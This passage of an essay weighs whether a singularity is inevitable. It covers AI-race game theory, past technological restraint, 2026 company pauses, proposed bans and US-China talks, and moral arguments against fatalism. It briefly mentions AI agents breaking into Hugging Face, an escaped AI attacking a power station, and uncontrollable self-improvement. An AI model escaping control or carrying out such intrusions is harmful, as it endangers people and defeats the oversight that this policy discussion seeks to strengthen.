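Vinge's argument rests on competition and doesn't need a law of history or unlimited time. He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". In his view, each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning such advances would only ensure that "someone else will get them first".

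The argument from competition is more convincing than Kurzweil's law because it explains the outcome by what people want. Automating its accounts lowers a company's costs, and having better drones gives an army an advantage. But the reasoning is weaker for the last step, building a superhuman machine. Vinge thought that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, and a country gains no advantage by building a machine it can't control. If leaders could see the last step coming, even selfish ones would have a reason to stop before it. However, they may not know which step is the last. Each improvement looks like another useful advance, and a country that stops too early loses the benefits of all the advances that would have been safe.

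Smith repeats Vinge's argument with present-day numbers. If an intelligence explosion happens once AI reaches some threshold, he says, halving the rate of progress would only delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it. Smith is "a little more optimistic" than Vinge and thinks frightened governments could arrange a slowdown, but he doesn't believe "for one minute" that they could arrange a halt.

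His arithmetic is right, but he is too quick to dismiss the extra years. If superintelligence would end all death, a five-year delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about four percentage points. Smith replies that research on controlling AI would fall behind at once in an explosion, however much had been done beforehand. That may be true of research that tries to keep up with the machines, but it is less obvious for research on giving the first machine good aims, which only has to succeed before the explosion starts.

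It is also odd to be so confident that governments could manage a slowdown but not a halt. To enforce a slowdown, they would need to know who owns the advanced chips, limit how many anyone may use at once, and punish cheating. Governments that could do all this could also lower the limit. A halt is certainly harder, because they would have to give up more and keep it going for much longer. But the difference is one of degree, and whether governments would go that far depends on how frightened they are.

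### The race as a game

Game theory makes Vinge's assumption explicit. In a simple model, two countries each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If both refrain, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets −4, because it falls under its rival's power. If both build, neither gains much of a lead and each gets 3. But if either builds, there is a chance *p* of a disaster in which both get −90 instead.

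These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A country that builds alone can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, which is 10 − 100*p*. A country that refrains while its rival builds can expect −4 − 86*p*. If both build, each can expect 3 − 93*p*.

| What happens | Your result with no risk | With a 5% risk | With a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 10 | 5 | −10 |
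| Only your rival builds | −4 | −8.3 | −21.2 |
| Both build | 3 | −1.65 | −15.6 |

If you expect your rival to refrain, building is better for you when 10 − 100*p* is more than 0, which means *p* is below 0.1. If you expect your rival to build, you get 3 − 93*p* by building and −4 − 86*p* by refraining. Building is then better by 7 − 7*p*, which is positive unless disaster is certain. So when the risk is below 10%, building is better for you whether or not your rival builds, and your rival is in the same position.

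At a 5% risk, both countries therefore build and each expects −1.65, although each would have had 0 if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. A promise to refrain would not help by itself, because each country could gain 5 by breaking it while the other kept its word. Here Vinge is right, at least for countries that can't enforce an agreement. (Below a risk of about 3%, there is no dilemma, because both countries prefer a race to mutual restraint.)

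At a 20% risk, your best choice depends on your rival's. If your rival refrains, you would lose 10 by building, so you refrain too. If your rival builds, you build too, since −15.6 is better than −21.2. Mutual restraint and mutual building are now both stable, because neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a deer only by working together. Each is tempted to chase a hare instead only if he thinks the other will desert him.

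The outcome then depends on what each country expects of the other. With these numbers, building is the better choice for a country only if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above 64%. A country that has no idea, and so puts the chance at 50%, does better to refrain. When the risk is only just above 10%, much less suspicion is enough to justify building. At a risk of 11%, building becomes the better choice once a country sees a 14% chance that its rival will build.

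So a more dangerous technology is easier to refrain from, provided that everyone sees the danger. This is a problem for Vinge's remark that progress would continue even if governments were in deadly fear of it. If they were that afraid, each would continue only because it expected the others to, and they could all stop if they had a credible way to reassure each other.

People who study the real race disagree about which game it is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. The size of the prize matters a great deal. If a lone builder got 4 instead of 10, building would dominate only if the risk were below about 4%. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence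 is so dangerous that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. At a meeting on AI safety in October, Conitzer heard some people describe the choice to start self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma and others explicitly deny that it was one.

### What the simple game leaves out

Real rivals are seldom equal. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leading country and a lagging one, each of which can race or pause. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and vary how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win. Both countries pause if the catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if it would be mild enough. Some cases in between are like the stag hunt, where each side does best by matching the other's choice. In others, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because it has little to lose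 and sees racing as its only chance to get ahead.

Roussel and colleagues find that a race is most likely when the countries are nearly level. A smaller advantage for the winner and some doubt about whether anyone can build a superintelligence both make a pause easier to sustain. They admit that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but think these conditions are improving as more people take the danger seriously. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, and the paper has not been peer reviewed, but it shows that self-interest doesn't always favour a race.

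The simple game also assumes that a second project adds no danger. This is reasonable if both countries use the same method, because it will either work for both or fail for both. But if each project has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, the risk rises to 36% when both countries build, and each country's expected payoff is about −30.5. A country that refrains while its rival builds has an expected payoff of −21.2, so it should refrain even if it is sure that its rival will build. Developers who say "if we don't, someone else will" are therefore assuming that their own project adds little to the risk of disaster.

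One confident country can start a race that a more cautious one doesn't want. Each acts on the risk it believes in, which may not be the true one. For example, a country that thinks the risk is 5% will build. A rival that thinks it is 20% would rather nobody built, but will build too once it expects the first to go ahead. To prevent this, the cautious country would have to persuade its rival of the danger or change the payoffs.

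Restraint becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If ten developers could each build a superintelligence, and each independently had a 95% chance of refraining, the chance that all ten would refrain would be only about 60%. With two developers, it would be about 90%. This is probably the best version of Vinge's argument today, because it takes only one developer to build a superintelligence even if all the others refrain. It also supports limiting the number of developers who have the means to build one.

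Governments can also change the payoffs. At a 5% risk, a lone builder expects to gain 5, so a penalty worth more than 5 would make mutual restraint stable. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the penalty has to be worth more than 10. History offers some evidence on whether governments can agree on such penalties and have the technical means to catch cheats.

### Whether technology drives itself

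Claims of inevitability often rely on technological determinism, Ellul's view that technology follows its own logic. Fisher and Severini find it in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. He sometimes explains progress by demand, costs and incentives, but at other times he writes as if technology were one enormous thing that determines its own future. "Technology wants to advance" is harmless as a figure of speech but not as a premise, because technologies don't want anything and people have to fund, build and buy each of them.

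The political theorist Langdon Winner examined the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He thought people drift into large technical systems without choosing them, then adjust their aims to suit the systems. On this view, technology can seem out of control because nobody is trying to control it, not because machines literally run society. Dotson (2015) credits Winner with the first analysis of what technological determinism means for politics, and notes that scholars widely regard the doctrine as hostile to democracy. If citizens believe a technology is coming anyway, they have no reason to debate whether they want it.

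In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more sympathetic account, arguing that determinists and their critics can both be right because they look at different scales. In any one decade, people are largely free to choose which technologies they adopt and how. Over centuries, countries that reject a technology with great military or economic value tend to lose out to those that accept it, so the long-term pattern can look as if nobody had a choice.

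This gives Vinge's argument a better foundation than any law about exponentials, but it has an important gap. Competition favours a technology that makes its owners stronger, and a superintelligence that killed its owners along with everyone else would not do that. But competition corrects such a mistake only after somebody has made it, so people would have to recognize this one in advance.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises determinism in forecasts where AI slowly takes power from people. He objects that the people in these forecasts offer no serious opposition, whereas real people organise, protest, pass laws, and sometimes refuse a thing simply because somebody is pushing it on them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also predicts that merely expecting a technological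 singularity could cause an upheaval, a "social singularity", before any machine capable of one exists.

His criticism applies to anyone who extrapolates a trend and assumes that nobody will react to it, though Vinge and Kurzweil are not his targets. It doesn't show that the reaction would succeed, or even slow anything down. A government that expected its rival to have a superintelligence within two years might panic and spend ten times as much on its own. The door metaphor is also a little too reassuring, because it describes one person at one door, while Vinge's point was that only one person in the crowd has to walk through.

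Jedlička adds that beliefs about the future can make themselves true. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fisher and Severini likewise conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. In the game, at a 20% risk, a country should refrain if it puts the chance of its rival building at 50%, but build if it puts that chance at 70%. A writer could therefore start the race by convincing both governments that nobody can stop it. At a 5% risk, such beliefs make no difference, because each country builds regardless of what it expects the other to do. Optimism about human nature would not be enough in that case, and the countries would need an agreement with penalties.

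Many alarming forecasts are less fatalistic than they sound. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than even chance that developers will have an AI able to fully automate AI research in 2027. He says the date would be later if companies or governments acted together to slow development. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, announced in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", but in the same post he asked the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

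The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, told a reporter that there is a feeling of "inevitability and helplessness" among people building AI, and that some want an outside force to stop them because they can't stop on their own. This wish makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma. At a 5% risk, a rule that bound both sides would raise each player's expected result from −1.65 to 0, so even a player racing as fast as possible should want one. The wish would be strange if they believed in a law of history, since no outside force could then help them.

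## Technologies that were refused or slowed, and attempts to slow AI

People have turned down valuable technologies before, so they don't always build whatever is possible and useful. These refusals are evidence that people can hold back, but they don't refute Bostrom's completion conjecture, which allows for delays of centuries. Lists of refusals can mislead because people compile them by looking for successes and may leave out failures. In 1899 Germany and several other powers promised not to fire shells that spread poison gas. In 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which arguably didn't break the promise as worded because no shells were used.

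The cases that bear most on AI are those in which somebody stood to gain a great deal by cheating.

### Cloning and recombinant DNA

Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Governments reacted quickly to the prospect of cloned babies. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks, nineteen European countries signed a protocol against it in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States never passed a national ban, and a 2005 United Nations declaration was not binding. Even so, nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced a child who is verifiably a clone.

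The temptation to clone humans was weak, however. Researchers needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly, infertile couples had other ways to have children, and a cloned baby would give no company or army an advantage. A related taboo was broken in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, although most scientists thought it far too early to try. A court jailed him for three years, after the girls had been born.

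In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus, for example, might escape. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US government adopted similar rules in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them.

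The moratorium lasted less than a year, and officials relaxed the rules once the experiments proved safer than people had feared. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria. The biologists badly wanted to be first, but they gave up only a few months. Most of them worked in universities that depended on public money, whereas AI companies depend on investors, who can move their money to a less cautious rival.

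### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which Joy took as his model for relinquishment, shows what can happen when countries promise restraint and nobody checks. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly under cover of a civilian drug organization. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

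The Soviet Union had less reason to cheat on the germ weapons treaty than a country would have to cheat on an AI treaty. Germs are hard to aim and slow to act, and the country already had thousands of nuclear warheads. It cheated anyway, so a ban on superintelligence that relied on promises would deserve little trust. The treaty helped make germ warfare disreputable, and most countries never tried to build the weapons. But a secret superintelligence could do more than the limited harm done by an unused germ programme, because it might act by itself.

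Nuclear weapons are a better test of restraint under strong temptation. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most of the others promised not to build any. Inspectors check their nuclear material, and countries that cheat risk sanctions or worse. American protection also gave countries like Japan and West Germany less reason to want a bomb. South Africa built six and dismantled them. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

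The military incentive to build nuclear weapons was about as strong as it is for AI, although no company could make a fortune by selling them to the public. Restraint worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to make and easy to recognize. Advanced chips might play a similar role in restraining AI. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty only slowed the spread of a weapon that already existed. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and limiting superintelligence to the same number would not reassure someone who thinks that one is enough to kill everyone.

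The first atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for slowing a technology. American scientists built it because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that the German project had made almost no progress, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the Manhattan Project for that reason.

### Who could have profited

AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of AI researchers, has also studied what it calls resisted technological temptations. These are cases where somebody could have gained from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them:

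- **Geoengineering.** Reflecting some sunlight back into space might be worth $1–10 trillion a year, at a thousandth of the cost. Scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Refusing it has sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
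- **Challenge trials.** Researchers could have tested covid vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers. Ethics boards rarely allow such trials, and the first one for a covid vaccine came after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Most people would not expect anyone to forgo sums this large. AI Impacts suggests that regulators can do so partly because they are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. An agency that licensed AI models might become reluctant to approve them for the same reason. The studies also found that limits on use can slow a technology's development. Engineers learn to build reactors cheaply by building many of them, so this learning stopped in countries that stopped building reactors. Limits on use would work less well for AI, because a company can improve a model and use it to improve the next one without releasing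 it.

The main weakness of the comparison with geoengineering, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is unclear who could have profited from it, since a company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone for doing so. Anthropic, by contrast, raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Taboos can also break suddenly. After the editor of a major climate journal defied the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

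AI Impacts adds that two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one, but that a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, even limiting AI as effectively as nuclear power has been limited would not be enough.

### Letters and a broken pledge

The Future of Life Institute made the first prominent attempt to stop the AI race with an open letter in March 2023. The institute asked every developer to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. No leading company paused, though tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including Musk, who announced his own AI company that July.

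Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a six-month pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the time. He says the models were so weak that studying their dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the six months to write laws and work out how to track chips, neither of which required better models.

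In October 2025 the institute tried again with a Statement on Superintelligence, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. *Tech Titans and Top Execs Unite to Halt the Race* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry. No developer gave up its plans, though a year later a ban on superintelligence was before Congress.

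In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports Vinge's argument from competition, because Anthropic had made safety part of its reputation and still decided that it could not stop while its rivals continued.

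The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had the milder aim of slowing the most advanced AI development. Amodei adopted the phrase two months later.

### The pauses of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents led companies to pause, which the letters had not done. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the two companies' pauses in August, and more pauses followed.

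| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models by trial and reward | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Training in its riskier simulated environments | Several weeks |
| Meta, by September | The release of its Muse model | Months |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident of better safeguards |
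| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI also shelved the public release of a model planned for October. So companies can stop for a while without waiting for their rivals, and anyone who thinks the race leaves them no choice has to explain why. But all these pauses were short or partial, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

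Not all competitors slowed down with them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans, notes that Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei had published his September essay because he thought that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one at Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits with government help, and that the United States seek coordination with China. He hoped these steps would gain a year or two.

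By the end of November the first step had begun at Anthropic, where outside evaluators had started work. The second step had produced no binding limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he asked Congress for laws to slow development. He also announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model.

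Amodei's most original proposal is a speed limit on self-improvement. Once a company had trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build its successors. If AI could design a better AI in ten days, a company could get through 36 generations in a year without the rule, but only five with a 60-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. The rule would therefore greatly slow an intelligence explosion while hardly affecting slower development. It would not limit how much more capable each generation could be, so Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain levels of ability unless their safety has improved to match, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He did not say what the levels should be.

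Anthropic now follows a weaker version of the rule, with a 14-day wait and an exemption for safety research. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Critics doubt that these measures change much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date or could check the new one, and that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay in October. Anthropic also kept releasing products on schedule. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei concedes will recover some of the lost time. Embedded evaluators could check the dates if they were free to publish their findings.

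Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, which is a real sacrifice but much less than the year or two he hoped for. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest. Anyone who can stop an AI company has a great deal of power, and a government might use it to favour its friends. That risk is a good reason to let courts review the regulator's decisions, but it also exists in the regulation of drugs and aircraft, which few people would leave unregulated.

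### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has refused to slow AI. The accord he signed with six technology executives in September relies mainly on voluntary audits. On 19 November, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said that superintelligence, his term for AI in general, was almost entirely positive and that the United States would not allow "globalist" rules to stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. But his administration gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

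At the same meeting, President Xi Jinping called for both countries to coordinate to keep AI under human control. The two countries had agreed in September to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that in mid-November it was still unclear whether the channel was working. The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

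None of this limits what either country may build. A working channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake, for instance if an escaped American AI broke into a Chinese power station and Beijing took it for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Xi's words weaken the claim that China would never discuss restraint, though they don't prove that it would accept inspections.

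### Wang's warning and the calls for a ban

On 22 November, Meta's Alexandr Wang asked the industry to stop treating superintelligence as inevitable and called the assumption lazy, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thought people could not keep control of unlimited self-improvement, or of machines a thousand times more capable than they are. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable".

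Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang promised no slowdown at Meta and asked for no government intervention. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China. Wang's post is still useful evidence, because companies can't easily claim they have no choice when the head of a leading project says the outcome depends on what they decide.

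In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is much broader than the usual meaning, and a court might have to decide whether existing models already qualify. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a ban in other countries, which would be necessary because a national ban would not bind China.

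The November elections improved the prospects for some kind of law. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a law that Trump opposed would need support from about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. In the Senate on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and repeated his demand for a ban. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no clear agreement on what a final law should contain, and cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

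Three less drastic bills would give a regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Geoffrey Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" to act.

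Even OpenAI now accepts limits in principle. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that on 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wanted shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. The next day Amazon released a large AI model that anyone can download and modify, and no regulator can recall such a model once people have copied it.

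### Preventing, delaying and steering

To prevent a singularity, people would have to permanently stop everyone from building a superintelligence. No past case of restraint has achieved anything close to this. Cloning was not very tempting, the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, and the nuclear treaty came after the bomb had been built. But these cases don't show that prevention is impossible, because leaders who feared that a superintelligence would kill them too would have much less reason to cheat than countries that wanted biological or nuclear weapons.

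Attempts to delay a technology have a much better record than attempts to stop it permanently. Opponents have held back nuclear power in some countries and geoengineering everywhere for decades, though this doesn't prove they could do so forever. Voluntary delays in AI have lasted weeks or months. A longer one would probably need a law in the United States and some arrangement with China, and neither exists yet.

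People have had the most success with steering a technology, which means changing how it develops without stopping it. The biologists at Asilomar did this within a year. In AI, evaluators now work inside at least one leading company, and others face a deadline to hire auditors. It is too early to say whether this has made AI models safer, and it may not be enough if the models improve faster than evaluators can understand them.

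Steering can also make the other two aims more practical. Inspectors who can enter a data centre to check that a company follows safety rules can also check that it has stopped training, and an agency that can attach conditions to a licence can also refuse one. People who think a ban is hopeless today therefore have a reason to build the institutions a ban would need.

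## What follows morally if it cannot be prevented

Some people think there is no point in asking whether a singularity would be good if it is coming anyway. Michael Rothschild took a similar view of capitalism, which he considered inevitable. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes his remark that being for or against a natural phenomenon is "a waste of time and mental energy".

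Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a more careful version in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026). He says that AI could plausibly kill everyone, and that an "elegant" slowdown would probably be good because people need more time to deal with AI. But he sees no coordinated global slowdown, so he asks how to live through the singularity. He offers a choice between exploring the future and "retreating from the present", meaning ignoring or dismissing what AI can do. He says governments that dismissed the early growth of covid could later only react to it.

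Pragmatic inevitability is, at its best, a moral argument about priorities. Someone who holds this view can care a great deal about what happens, and even dread it, but thinks that preparing for a singularity does more good than protesting against it. Similarly, a town that expects a hurricane on Friday should spend the week boarding up windows and evacuating the hospital, because it can't stop the storm.

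Clark's choice between exploring the future and retreating from the present leaves out people who take AI as seriously as he does and want to stop it. He also shows only that AI development isn't slowing down, not that it can't. Six months later, Anthropic, one of the competitors he describes, delayed training its next model, which shows that developers have some control over AI that nobody has over a hurricane.

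### Why an unavoidable event still needs judging

An earthquake that nobody could have prevented is still bad for the people it buries, even if it is nobody's fault. After an earthquake destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755, the Portuguese government had new buildings put up around flexible timber frames that could survive shaking. It did this because it thought another earthquake would be terrible, even though it could not prevent one.

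Even if a singularity can't be prevented in practice, people who want to steer it still have to decide which outcomes are better. A successionist and a neo-Luddite could agree that superintelligence is certain and still prepare for it in opposite ways. The successionist might try to give the machines rich lives of their own, while the neo-Luddite might try to protect places where people could live without them.

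Judging something bad also gives people a reason to check whether it is unavoidable. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 because campaigners thought slavery was wrong and refused to treat its long history as proof that it would continue. A sensible person in the 1770s might have called slavery a permanent part of human life, because it had existed in most societies historians knew about.

The step from "it will happen" to "don't bother opposing it" sometimes holds, because people have limited time and money. Suppose a campaigner could work for a ban that would do 100 units of good, or for a safety rule that would do 10 and has a 20% chance of passing. The safety rule is worth 2 units on average. If the ban has a 1% chance, it is worth 1 unit and she should work on the rule, but at 5% it is worth 5 units and she should work on the ban. The ban is the better choice only if its chance is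 above 2%, and people who call a singularity inevitable seldom give a number precise enough to show whether it is.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers knew a more extreme argument for doing nothing, which they called the idle or lazy argument. Suppose you are ill. You are fated either to recover or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

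Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this conclusion. According to Cicero, he replied that some events are fated only together with others. If Laius is fated to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, you may be fated to recover because you call a doctor, in which case calling one is not pointless.

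In the idle argument, the patient who doesn't call the doctor wrongly infers "this will happen whatever I do" from "this will happen". People who believe a singularity is inevitable can make the same mistake, for example by saying that safety research is useless because the outcome is already settled. Even if a singularity is certain, it will come because people fund it, design it and build the data centres, and its results may depend on how they do so.

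Chrysippus's reply shows that action can matter in a world governed by fate, but not that any particular action will. Some patients die whatever the doctor does, and if every superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, no amount of preparation would help. People who believed this would have no reason to adopt pragmatic inevitability, because trying to steer the event would not change its outcome. They could still try to delay it, since an extra decade of life is worth having.

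### What people can still owe

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. So if nobody can prevent a singularity, nobody has a duty to prevent it. But the principle is easy to misapply when a task needs several people. Suppose a child is trapped under a car that takes eight people to lift, and eight bystanders are nearby. None of them can lift the car alone, but that doesn't excuse them if they all walk away. Each ought at least to offer help and call the others over. Similarly, even if no single company or country can prevent a singularity, each may have a duty to seek an agreement with the rest.

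A person can also be to blame for being unable to do something. A man who gambles away the rent can't pay it, but he has still wronged his landlord. A company that says it can't slow down because it has promised investors rapid growth is in a similar position, since it chose to make the promise.

Even if prevention is impossible for everyone together, people may have duties about:

- **Timing.** A singularity in 2050 would give people more time to learn how to make machines safe than one in 2030, though people who might have been cured would die in the meantime.
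- **Manner.** Developers can choose which systems to build, how thoroughly to test them and whom to tell about the results.
- **Distribution.** Clark expects a shortage of computers for at least the next few years, so societies will have to decide whether to leave their use to the market or reserve some for work with wider benefits.

Vinge accepted duties of this sort even though he thought prevention was hopeless. "And yet: we are the initiators", he wrote, comparing people to whoever sets off an avalanche. He suggested more work on machines that strengthen human minds, instead of relying only on machines that think on their own. His ideas included chess teams of people and computers, and direct links between computers and the nervous system. He had hoped for a clearly safer route, but admitted that some of these ideas were "a little scary" and that it might not be clear how to guide events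 in the right direction.

People can hardly have a duty to steer a singularity in the right direction if nobody can know which direction that is. They may still have a duty to find out, and some choices are already clear enough. For example, testing a system before connecting it to the internet is better than testing it afterwards.

Inevitability doesn't remove blame either. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* argues against the principle that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt imagines a man who decides to do something terrible. Unknown to him, someone else would have forced him to do it if he had changed his mind, but never had to step in. The man could not have avoided the act, yet he seems fully responsible, because he did it for his own reasons. Similarly, a company that builds a dangerous machine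 for profit isn't innocent merely because circumstances would have forced it to build the machine anyway.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

People often defend work on dangerous AI by saying that somebody else would do it if they refused. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). His main example is a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country didn't do such research, but says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he doesn't. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse from a hired killer, but it is difficult to refute if only consequences matter.

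An AI researcher who fears superintelligence and has an offer from a leading laboratory might tell herself that one more researcher will hardly change anything. Glover answers this kind of reasoning with a story in which a hundred bandits attack a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has plainly done harm. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit claims to be innocent because no villager can notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

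A very small share of a very large harm can matter. Suppose that 1,000 equally productive researchers would build a superintelligence in five years, and that progress is proportional to their number. If one more researcher joined them, she would bring it forward by about 0.1%, or nearly two days. If each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, arriving two days earlier would cause about 410,000 more deaths on average. A superintelligence that ended all death would also save about 310,000 people by arriving two days earlier, so her net effect would be about 100,000 more deaths. If a year's delay cut the risk by only half a point, she would save about 100,000 lives on balance. The number of researchers and the effect of delay are invented, but her choice would matter under either assumption about delay.

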